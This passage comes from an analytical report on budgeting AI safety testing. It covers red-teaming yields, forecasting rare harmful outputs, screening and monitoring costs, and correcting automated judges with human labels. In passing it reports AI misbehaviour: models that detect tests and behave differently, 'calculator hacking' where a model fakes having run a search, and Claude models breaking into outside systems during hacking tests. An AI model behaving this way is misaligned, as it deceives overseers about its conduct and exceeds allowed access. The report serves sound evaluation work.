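On this projection, the payer should run about 1,800 more tests, at a cost of about $9,000, and expect to find 10 new types. Experts would have charged $25,000 to find the same number.

The average cost per type is again a poor guide to when to switch methods. After 2,800 tests, the tool has found 34 types for $14,000, or about $410 each, but at that point the next finding costs about the same from either method.

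The threshold is imprecise. At 2,800 tests, 0.2% corresponds to between five and six types seen once. If the tool has seen four such types, the estimated cost of finding the next new type is $3,500, and if it has seen seven, $2,000. Chance alone could easily produce either count. It would be reasonable to bring in an expert for a few days when the estimate is in this range and compare what each method finds, without waiting for the estimate to cross the threshold.

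The tool's price has to include triage. If reviewers spend $500 confirming each new type the tool finds, the tool costs $3,000 per new type at a discovery probability of 0.2%, and the payer should switch methods at 0.25%. Reading duplicates also costs money, and the number of duplicates per new type rises as the campaign goes on.

The experts' price can also rise as safeguards improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the expert time needed to defeat a leading system's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. If the experts' price in the example rose to $10,000 and the tool's yield stayed the same, the threshold would drop to 0.05% and the switch should come after about 4,200 tests. But better safeguards would probably lower the tool's yield too, so the switch should come sooner than that.

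Deciding when to stop testing is also separate from deciding when to switch methods. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the total cost of fuzzing, including infrastructure, running time and handling each bug, with the cost of patching the vulnerabilities that fuzzing would have prevented. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects an average missed failure to cost it $50,000 should keep testing after the tool passes $2,500 per finding, and should stop only when every available method costs more than $50,000 per finding. Many of the harms that matter most in AI safety fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own costs will stop too early.

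### How fast the cost rises

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured the decline on a large scale. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, then calculated what each campaign would have found with more machines. They concluded that each additional vulnerability requires exponentially more machines in the same time, or exponentially more time on the same machines. Adding machines is much more effective for finding the same vulnerabilities faster. By their calculation, 512 machines would need less than a minute to produce crashes in the 166 test campaigns that one machine crashed in almost six hours.

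They imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and finds five critical bugs in a month. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. This favors the defender, but only against attackers who use the same methods.

If a single test reveals failure type *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of types found after *n* tests is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all types. Each term stays near zero until *n* gets close to 1 ÷ *pᵢ*, and then rises quickly towards one. Suppose the most common type occurs in 1 test in 100, the next in 1 in 200, the next in 1 in 400, and so on. Each doubling of the number of tests then uncovers about one more type. At $5 a test, finding the first type costs roughly $500, and reaching the eighth costs roughly $64,000 in total, with half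 of it spent after finding the seventh.

The result depends on failures having a long tail of this kind. Böhme and Falk point out that it fails if all types are equally common or only one remains. Someone paying to find one particular failure therefore gets a better return, because while the chance of finding it is small, doubling the tests roughly doubles that chance.

A long tail would also change the projections in the worked example. Twelve types seen once and six seen twice are what one would expect if every doubling of the tests found about eight new types. In that case, the number of types seen once would stay near 12 however long the tool ran, and the discovery probability would fall to 0.2% at 6,000 tests instead of 2,800. By then the tool would have found about 45 types, more than the Chao1 estimate of 36. Both projections give about 32 types at 2,000 tests, so the payer could not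 tell early on which was right. Recounting every few hundred tests is therefore safer than fixing the switching date in advance.

Ecological data give some reason to trust projections over a moderate range. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) tests a newer family of estimators on bacteria from human skin, where a sample of 1,221 contained 182 species. The estimates were reasonably accurate when they used only 20% of the sample, equivalent to projecting a survey to five times its size. In the same paper, two older estimators, relatives of Chao1, did best when all species were equally common, which failures are unlikely to be.

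On three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk tested longest, the fuzzer added new inputs to its collection even more slowly than the exponential rule predicts. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines would have covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight. But on libxml2, coverage suddenly began rising faster after a slow period. A plateau can therefore end if the tool reaches a part of the program that it had not reached before, and an AI model may well have such parts too.

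*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest comparable figures for AI testing. An automated tool attacked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit. The reported average cost was $12.50 per vulnerability. If that average applies to the 1,000-prompt run, each prompt cost about 59 cents, and the two additional vulnerabilities found with the 2,000-prompt limit cost about $290 each. Differences this small could be chance, and the study covers mainly one model, but the pattern fits a steep rise in the cost of each additional vulnerability.

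Changing the tool made far more difference than running it longer. When Wei and colleagues removed the component that writes attack instructions for each category of failure, the count fell from 47 to 31. In a separate 20-hour comparison, the competing methods found most of their vulnerabilities early and then levelled off, while the full tool kept finding new ones. Several security practitioners similarly responded to Böhme and Falk's paper by saying that the answer was a better fuzzer, not more machines. A payer whose tool is no longer finding much should therefore get quotes for improving or replacing it as well as for human testers.

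### New testers or more hours from the same ones

A payer must also choose between keeping the current testers for longer and bringing in others. The best evidence on this choice comes from bug bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that a person's chance of making another discovery in the same programme falls sharply, while rewards for later discoveries rise steeply but not enough to compensate. The study concludes that companies benefit from the variety of people a bounty attracts, and recommends encouraging testers to move between programmes.

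When testers are paid by the hour, bringing in a new one can cost less per finding than keeping the current one. Suppose a tester at $150 an hour found three types of problem in the first 40 hours and will probably find one more in the next 40. That additional type costs $6,000. A newcomer at the same rate might find two unreported types in 40 hours, at $3,000 each plus a share of the cost of recruitment, briefing and secure access. The newcomer is cheaper per finding if those extra costs total less than $6,000.

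Bringing in new testers will probably help find ordinary jailbreaks, but it may not help with biological threats, because experts are scarce and the funder may have to vet them. Some failures appear only when one person works on the same idea for days, so a funder who rotates testers weekly will rarely find them. The evidence from bug bounties is about ordinary software and comes from people who chose their own targets and hours, so it supports using new testers more than it supports any particular rotation schedule.

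When no one else is available to hire, the payer can give the same testers a new target. *Given Enough Eyeballs* advises companies to point out major changes in their code so that testers concentrate on them. For an AI developer, that might mean showing testers which tools or safeguards are new since the last model. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* offers evidence that teams of human bug hunters do better when they look briefly at many targets before examining any one closely. That approach also delays the point when each tester runs out of ideas on a single target.

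Competition for testers also affects when to switch methods. In the bounty study, existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. AI developers that test at the same time may likewise be bidding for the same few specialists. If so, fees would rise, and each developer should use the higher price in the switching rule.

Automated testing may also benefit from using different attacker models. Running the same model for another thousand tests is like paying the same human tester for more hours, while a model from another developer may produce attacks that the first never would. The benefit depends on how much the models' attacks differ, which a payer can check cheaply by counting how many of the new model's first 100 findings are already known.

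### Applying the estimates to AI systems

The formulas assume that every test is an independent draw from the same source. A model's answers can vary randomly without violating this assumption, as long as the odds stay the same from one test to the next. The assumption fails when something carries over between tests, such as an agent's memory or the files it has changed. Böhme recommends starting every test from the same state, which is easy in a simulated office but not on live websites.

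A bigger problem is that testers adapt. If an attacker model finds a trick that works and uses it for the next 500 tests, the number of tests rises while the number of types seen once does not. The discovery probability then falls towards the threshold only because the tool has stopped looking elsewhere. Something similar happened when Wei and colleagues removed the rule that forced their tool to vary its attacks. It found 39 vulnerabilities in four categories, compared with 47 in six with the rule. A person who deliberately looks in neglected places causes the opposite error, since new types then appear faster than the formula predicts.

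The estimates can still be useful when testers adapt. Böhme tested them on AFL, a fuzzer that builds on inputs that have already triggered new program behaviour, in runs on six programs totalling 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the runs went on. This result is encouraging, but AI attackers change their behaviour more radically than AFL, so it does not guarantee that the estimates will be accurate for them. A cautious payer would calculate the discovery probability separately for each category of harm and start a new count whenever the testers change their approach.

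Checking the estimate repeatedly adds another error, because a payer who checks every 100 tests and switches the first time the estimate falls below 0.2% will sometimes be reacting to a chance dip. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure, and this bound remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The bound is higher than the simple estimate, so it keeps the tool running longer, but it suits a payer who intends to use the result as evidence of safety as well as to choose the next method.

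The model also changes, often during the campaign. When a developer retrains it to remove the failures found so far, the old counts no longer describe the current model. Retraining may also remove some undiscovered failures, and it may introduce new ones. The developer should keep the old tests, since rerunning them is cheap, but it needs to start a new discovery curve. It can usually tell from the first few hundred tests on the new version whether the tool has become productive again.

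What counts as one finding affects these estimates as well as the price per finding. Suppose a reviewer in the worked example looks at the 12 types seen once and concludes that six of them are variants of common failures already on the list. The tool has now found 18 types, the discovery probability is 0.6%, and the estimated total falls from 36 to 21. The next new type costs $833 instead of $417, although the chatbot has not changed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* uses a GPT-5.6 Sol judge to group failures by mitigation, which roughly means that two failures count as one type if one fix would deal with both. The payer must apply the same definition to the tool's findings and the experts' findings, or the switching rule will compare two different things.

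A low discovery probability also does not account for failures that the checking process cannot recognise. Böhme makes this point about ordinary software, where a fuzzer may trigger a serious security breach without any sign of it. Likewise, if an automated judge passes every dangerous answer about laboratory work, the tool will seem to have stopped finding failures. Experts may then be worth hiring well above the threshold, because they would be finding failures that the tool cannot recognise.

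The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report writes in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A discovery curve from such a model describes how it behaves when tested. More tests of the same kind would make the curve more precise but no more relevant to real use, so the money would be better spent on making the tests realistic.

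The basic rule treats all failure types as equally important, but the rare ones may be the worst. The severity points from the earlier cost comparison can partly correct for this. The tool's findings averaged 1.4 points each and the experts' averaged 3.5, so one expert finding at $2,500 was worth as much as 2.5 tool findings at $1,000 each. The payer should therefore switch when the tool's rate of new findings per test falls to 0.5% ($5 ÷ $1,000). The projection in the table reaches that rate after about 1,900 tests instead of 2,800.

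This correction assumes that the tool's next findings will be about as serious as its earlier ones, which the payer can check against the record of past findings. If the types of failure that took longest to find were also the most harmful, it is worth running the tool for longer than the average suggests. Extra tests are most useful where such failures are likely. Böhme notes that interesting behaviour in software is often confined to a few narrow sets of inputs, such as files that begin with exactly the right code, which random testing seldom reaches. With a chatbot, the equivalent might be an unusual language or the fourth hour of a long task. A thousand tests aimed at such a region may find failures that a million general ones would miss, though some failures are so rare that they will appear only after release.

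## Testing that grows with deployment volume

The number of rare failures that appear after release depends on how much people use the model. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, then over *N* independent conversations

*chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance rises like this:

| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
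|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 100 |

A developer who tests a million conversations will probably not see this failure, but users of a popular chatbot will run into it repeatedly. The volume in the bottom row is plausible, since people send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

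### What a clean test result rules out

The developer doesn't know *p* and has to infer it from tests. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, 30,000 clean tests put it below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Over a million conversations, that still allows 100 failures. Over a billion, it allows 100,000. A payer can work backwards from the number of failures it would tolerate:

*clean tests needed ≈ 3 × N ÷ failures tolerated*

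To establish an upper bound of one failure per billion conversations, on average, the developer needs 3 billion tests without a failure, which cost $30 million at one cent each. An average of one failure still means a 63% chance of at least one. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 58 billion clean tests and more than $580 million. The one-cent price is for short chats. A long hacking test costs $350 an attempt by the lower estimate given earlier, so even 30,000 clean tests would cost $10.5 million.

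The number of tests worth buying therefore depends on the harm. A developer might accept up to 100,000 rude replies in a billion conversations, and can check that limit for $300. But even one usable answer about growing a pathogen in a billion conversations may be too many, and testing to that limit costs 100,000 times as much.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tried the original wording 30,000 times would almost certainly have seen no failure, and would have put the rate below 1 in 10,000. More repetitions of that wording would not have revealed the higher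 rate. The models were small, and the example uses the worst of 25 rewordings, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

### Tests drawn from real conversations

Developers can make tests realistic by replaying what users have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated judge checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later compare the forecast with the actual rate.

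Across several GPT-5-series releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the subset of behaviours that OpenAI's older sets of difficult prompts also cover, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older prompts.

However, a much cheaper forecast had a similar average score for GPT-5.4. It assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and many rates hardly changed. The replayed conversations were more useful for rates that did change, which a developer cannot identify in advance.

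The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations but later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Over a billion conversations, the forecast rate would give 17,000 cases and the measured rate would give 352,000. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, which better engineering may reduce.

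Replaying conversations also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to its rate for real ones.

Assessors still need to test at high volume. Before examining GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that it would contain no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and their audit found none. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also criticises the method for losing resolution when events are rare enough.

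Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's conversation logs, but they can try the method on public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough for evaluators to identify the more common failures, at least in ordinary chat.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

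A forecast can sometimes replace tests that are too expensive to run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, developed mainly at Anthropic. An ordinary test asks a model each question once and records whether the answer was harmful. The new method estimates each question's *elicitation probability*, which is the share of answers that would be harmful if the question were asked many times. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 and gives a harmful answer once, the request has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, but the model will almost certainly pass the ordinary test.

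The researchers start with a few hundred questions from the same source as those expected after release. They measure the elicitation probability *q* of each question and keep the ten highest. They convert these to scores, −ln(−ln *q*), and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to make forecasts for larger numbers of questions. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under this theory, such extremes can follow three shapes, and the researchers assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the plot straight.

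A hypothetical example shows what the line implies. Write the highest elicitation probability as 1 in 10ᵏ. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies *k* by the same factor, here two-thirds:

| Questions | *k* | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
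| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who asked the first 1,000 questions once each would probably see no failure, but the forecast is that a million questions would include one that draws a harmful answer about once in every 15 tries. If users ask each question once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of the questions' chances of a harmless answer. This is the formula at the start of this section, except that *p* now differs from question to question.

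Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100,000 prompts that a model had generated from each question. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% over a wider range of sample sizes.

The average error over the wider range was a factor of about 50, so if 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities. Forecasting 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million makes little difference for a single prompt, but it makes more difference when users send billions of prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and they made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72%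 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. Measuring the probability of *any* harmful answer requires asking each question many times. In a smaller experiment that used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability of a harmful answer would exceed one-half.

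In these experiments, the largest simulated deployment was less than a thousand times the size of the test, but forecasting from 1,000 questions to a billion means extrapolating a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but they did not test it. They also assumed that questions after release would come from the same source as the test questions, which will not hold for attackers who learn from each refusal.

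### Splitting a budget between cheap and expensive attackers

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how to allocate computing power. A tester looking for the most effective attack prompt can have either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the prompts. In the experiment, each Sonnet prompt used as much of the budget as 10 to 100 Haiku prompts, and the budget covered 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku prompts. For example, if the budget covered 50,000 Haiku prompts and each Sonnet prompt used as much as 10 of them, the tester could generate either 50,000 prompts with Haiku or 5,000 with Sonnet.

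The tester first tries 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, fits a line to each set of results, and spends the budget on the model with the better forecast. This method picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. It was right 79% of the time when the two options differed more than a hundredfold in the probability they reached. In one case, it correctly favored Haiku even though Sonnet's results improved faster with each additional prompt, because the budget bought ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

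A nine-point improvement is modest, and the experiment's budgets do not appear to include the trial prompts. At a tenfold price difference, 1,000 trial prompts from each model cost as much as 11,000 Haiku prompts, more than the smallest budget. A trial with 100 from each costs 11% of that budget. A payer should therefore keep the trial small, and skip it if the two tools seem about equally good.

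### Later work on the forecasts

Later researchers have mostly worked on measuring elicitation probabilities more efficiently. Angell and colleagues make a copy of the model more likely to misbehave, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly sampling the original model. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

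A saving of that size matters for the budget, but the method currently requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

Angell and colleagues also found that estimates from one set of questions could predict the worst results in another. This is encouraging but not a hard test of forecasting. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the other 70%, so the second set was only 2.3 times the size of the first. Because they divided the questions at random, rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both sets.

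*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate the small probabilities that the forecasts need. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method outside language models and trains the system under test so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. Both make the approach more useful, but a funder would learn more from a comparison of a forecast with the failures in a billion real conversations.

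### The cost of screening live use

After release, developers can check conversations as they happen. This part of the budget grows with traffic, because each additional conversation needs its own check. Developers usually report the extra computing power as a percentage of what the model itself uses.

The published overheads of screening conversations have fallen sharply. *Exstill* (2026) collects several of them. Anthropic's 2025 system used classifiers, which are models trained to recognise forbidden requests and answers. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic puts the overhead of a later version at about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. If serving a conversation costs one cent, screening a billion conversations costs $2.37 million at the older rate and about $100,000 at the newer one.

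The 1% overhead may not hold for another product, because it depends on the model's running cost and the length of conversations. If the same classifiers screened a model that cost a fifth as much to run, the overhead would be 5%. Anthropic calculated the 1% for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) from 1,000 pairs of messages and replies sampled from its own chatbot's traffic.

Much of the saving comes from giving most conversations only a cheap check:

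*screening cost per conversation = cheap check + share passed on × expensive check*

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a cheap classifier screens every conversation and passes 10% of them to an expensive one. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much per conversation, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the expensive check, a saving of 57% over running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of the remaining cost, so it is the first place to look for further savings. However, if it fails to flag a harmful conversation, the expensive classifier never checks that conversation.

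Screening also inconveniences users when it refuses harmless queries. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the newer system refused 0.05% of them, which would be 500,000 refusals per billion harmless queries. These refusals don't appear in the computing bill, but the developer may lose customers because of them.

Agents are more expensive to monitor than chatbots because the monitor has to follow long sequences of actions. OpenAI monitors all tool use in the public version of Astra for misaligned behaviour and acknowledges a significant computing cost, according to *Exstill*, which gives no figure. In experiments described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, a monitor's accuracy in detecting unauthorised tasks depended on how capable it was relative to the agent it was watching. A developer that upgrades its agents may therefore have to upgrade their monitors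 too, which could raise costs even if traffic stays the same.

### How much people can read

Human review can cost more than the screening software. Suppose the software flags 1 conversation in 10,000 for human review, at $20 per review. A billion conversations then require 100,000 reviews, which cost $2 million, or 20 times the computing cost of screening at a 1% overhead. If traffic grows tenfold and the review budget doesn't, the software must flag a smaller share of conversations, or reviewers will fall behind.

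People also need to read some conversations that the software did not flag, to find out what it misses. The sample needed to estimate the *rate* of missed failures stays the same size however much traffic grows. Reading 30,000 unflagged conversations at $20 each costs $600,000 and, if all are harmless, puts that rate below 1 in 10,000. The sample has to grow with traffic only if the payer wants to limit the *number* of missed failures. Combining a small human sample with automated scores can reduce the amount of reading.

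Outsiders can study samples of live use too. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses designed by Stanford, Oxford and METR on about 250,000 conversations each. If an analysis that can reliably detect a certain failure found no cases, the failure rate would be below about 1.2 in 100,000, which still allows up to about 12,000 cases in a billion conversations. The pilot excluded business customers and developers who build products on Claude, so that limit would not apply to their use.

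The share of agent activity inside AI companies that people review is hard to establish. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. The summary gives no figure for how much activity went without human review.

After Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Simple software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. At five minutes each, people would have needed 40 million hours to read all 481 million. A hundred reviewers working for a year could have read about 2.4 million, or 0.5%. They would probably have read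 fewer, because agent transcripts often take much longer than five minutes.

It is important to know whether monitoring software covers every use of a model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that it has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. A large gap can go unnoticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, while around 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there. A developer can find such gaps cheaply by regularly sending a known test case through every route people use to reach the model and checking that the software flags it.

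### Testing again after each update

The cost of repeated testing follows the number of updates, not the number of users:

*yearly cost = updates per year × cost of one run*

Rerunning 30,000 one-cent tests every week costs about $15,600 a year. Rerunning the long hacking tests described earlier costs $174,000 to $540,000 each time, so even monthly runs would cost $2.1 million to $6.5 million a year. It makes sense to run the cheap tests after every change and the expensive ones when a change could plausibly affect the result.

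*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, frequently retests its AI agents by running simulated customer conversations before changes go live. Running 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and staff have to keep the two aligned, so a rerun costs more than the computing bill. A hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is likely below about 3%. A test of this size is good at catching changes that break something outright, but it can easily miss one that harms 1 customer in 1,000.

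Retesting only when the model changes may not be enough. For the typical misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between models. Changes in the model's standing instructions and in what users ask may each explain part of this. A developer could replay a fresh sample of conversations every month, even if it has changed nothing itself.

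### Software finds what it has been told to look for

The case for automation is strong at this scale because nobody can hire enough people to read a billion conversations, while a classifier can process them all for a small fraction of the cost of producing them. But the classifier detects only the kinds of failure it was trained to recognise, even if its coverage increases from 1% to 100% of traffic.

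Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, for example, lists 15,079 reports that the company sent to the US clearing house for child-safety cases in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching files against a database of known abuse images, and 13% from a classifier that can recognise new ones, but someone still had to define the category and train the classifier. The figures cannot measure how much material both tools missed.

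The hacking incidents were a failure that was not on the list, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release did not anticipate them. It had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real internet. Once the company knew what to look for, it could use software to search 481 million transcripts. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it left out some of the runs that had internet access.

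There is some evidence that software can add to the list of behaviours to test for. Williams and colleagues used a model to audit replayed conversations for any kind of misbehaviour, and found that the audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, although nobody had been testing for it. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. An automated audit is still cheap enough to be worth running, but a payer who relies on it to find rare or unfamiliar harms is assuming an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

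If an expert finds a new kind of failure for $2,500 and the developer adds it to the classifier, the software can look for it in every later conversation and in any earlier ones the developer has kept. Spread over a billion conversations, the expert's fee is $2.50 per million. The larger the deployment, the more a developer can afford to pay experts to find new kinds of failure.

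## Combining automated scores with a small number of human judgements

Once an expert has found a new kind of failure, the developer needs to know how often it happens. People can estimate this by reading a large random sample of answers, but at $20 per answer this is expensive. An automated judge, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, can read far more for the same money. However, its errors don't average out over a larger sample. A judge that mistakes cautious medical advice for dangerous advice will keep doing so however many answers it reads.

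The payer can have an automated judge label everything and people label a random sample, then use the sample to estimate how far off the judge's rate is. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the labels.

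### Correcting the judge with a sample

Suppose a developer has 14,000 of its chatbot's answers to medical questions and wants to know what share are unsafe. The judge labels all of them and flags 1,750, or 12.5%. People then label 300 answers chosen at random, without seeing the judge's labels, and find 30 unsafe, or 10%. In the same 300, the judge flagged 36, or 12%: it caught 27 of the 30 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 9 safe ones. The judge therefore overstated the rate by 2 points in the sample, and the developer subtracts those 2 points from the judge's overall rate:

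*estimated rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample*

The estimate is 12.5% − 2% = 10.5%. Its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, against 1.7 for the 300 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label more than twice as many answers to reach the same precision. The judge improves precision because it disagrees with the people on only 12 of the 300 answers, so the correction varies less from sample to sample than a failure rate estimated from the human labels alone.

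A bad judge can make this simple version less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge:

*estimated rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)*

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The software chooses λ from the data. In the example, λ is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 10.4% with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The paper reports that the weighted version is essentially never worse than either alternative, though choosing λ adds some error when there are very few human labels.

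*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the correction is valid only if the judge produced its labels independently of the sample. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit the 300 human labels can't use those labels to measure the judge's errors. The judge would look more accurate on those answers than on the other 13,700, and the correction would be too small.

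### What the combination costs

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the cheapest way to reach a given precision with and without a judge:

*human labels only: cost = c_H·θ(1 − θ) ÷ τ²*

*human and judge labels: cost = (√(c_H·A) + √(c_L·D))² ÷ τ²*

They wrote the formulas for the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same for the share of unsafe ones.

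| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | True share of unsafe answers | 0.1 |
| τ | Standard error the payer will accept | 0.01 |
| c_H | Cost of one human label | $20 |
| c_L | Cost of one judge label | $0.02 |
| A | Uncertainty that only more human labels reduce | 0.03 |
| D | Uncertainty that more judge labels reduce | 0.06 |

A standard error of 0.01 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 percentage points either way. Reaching that precision with human labels alone takes 900 of them and costs $18,000. Using the judge as well reduces the cost to (√0.6 + √0.0012)² ÷ 0.0001, or about $6,550, which pays for about 313 human labels ($6,270) and 14,000 judge labels ($280).

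The values of A and D depend on how good the judge is and on how the payer corrects it. For the weighted version of prediction-powered inference, they follow from a variance formula that Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) give in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*:

*A = θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) and D = θ(1 − θ)ρ²*

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. The values in the table correspond to ρ² = 2/3. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones has a ρ² very close to this.

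Even free judge labels would only bring the cost down to $6,000, so a payer has little to gain from a cheaper judge. A better judge would save much more. If ρ² rose to 0.8, the cost would fall to about $4,070, or to $5,180 if its labels cost ten times as much. The required precision does not affect which method is cheaper, because halving τ quadruples the cost of both.

Choi and colleagues use a different correction, which is less favourable to the judge. They use human-labelled examples to estimate how often the judge catches a failure and how often it raises a false alarm, then work backwards from the share of answers it flags. For the judge with rates of 90% and 3%, their formulas give a cost of about $9,900, excluding the cost of finding the examples. The calculation requires about 77 answers already known to be unsafe, and people would have to read about 770 random answers to find that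 many, at a cost of $15,400. Prediction-powered inference needs only the random sample, which it also uses as direct evidence of the failure rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out the conditions under which it is strictly more precise than corrections like the one Choi and colleagues use.

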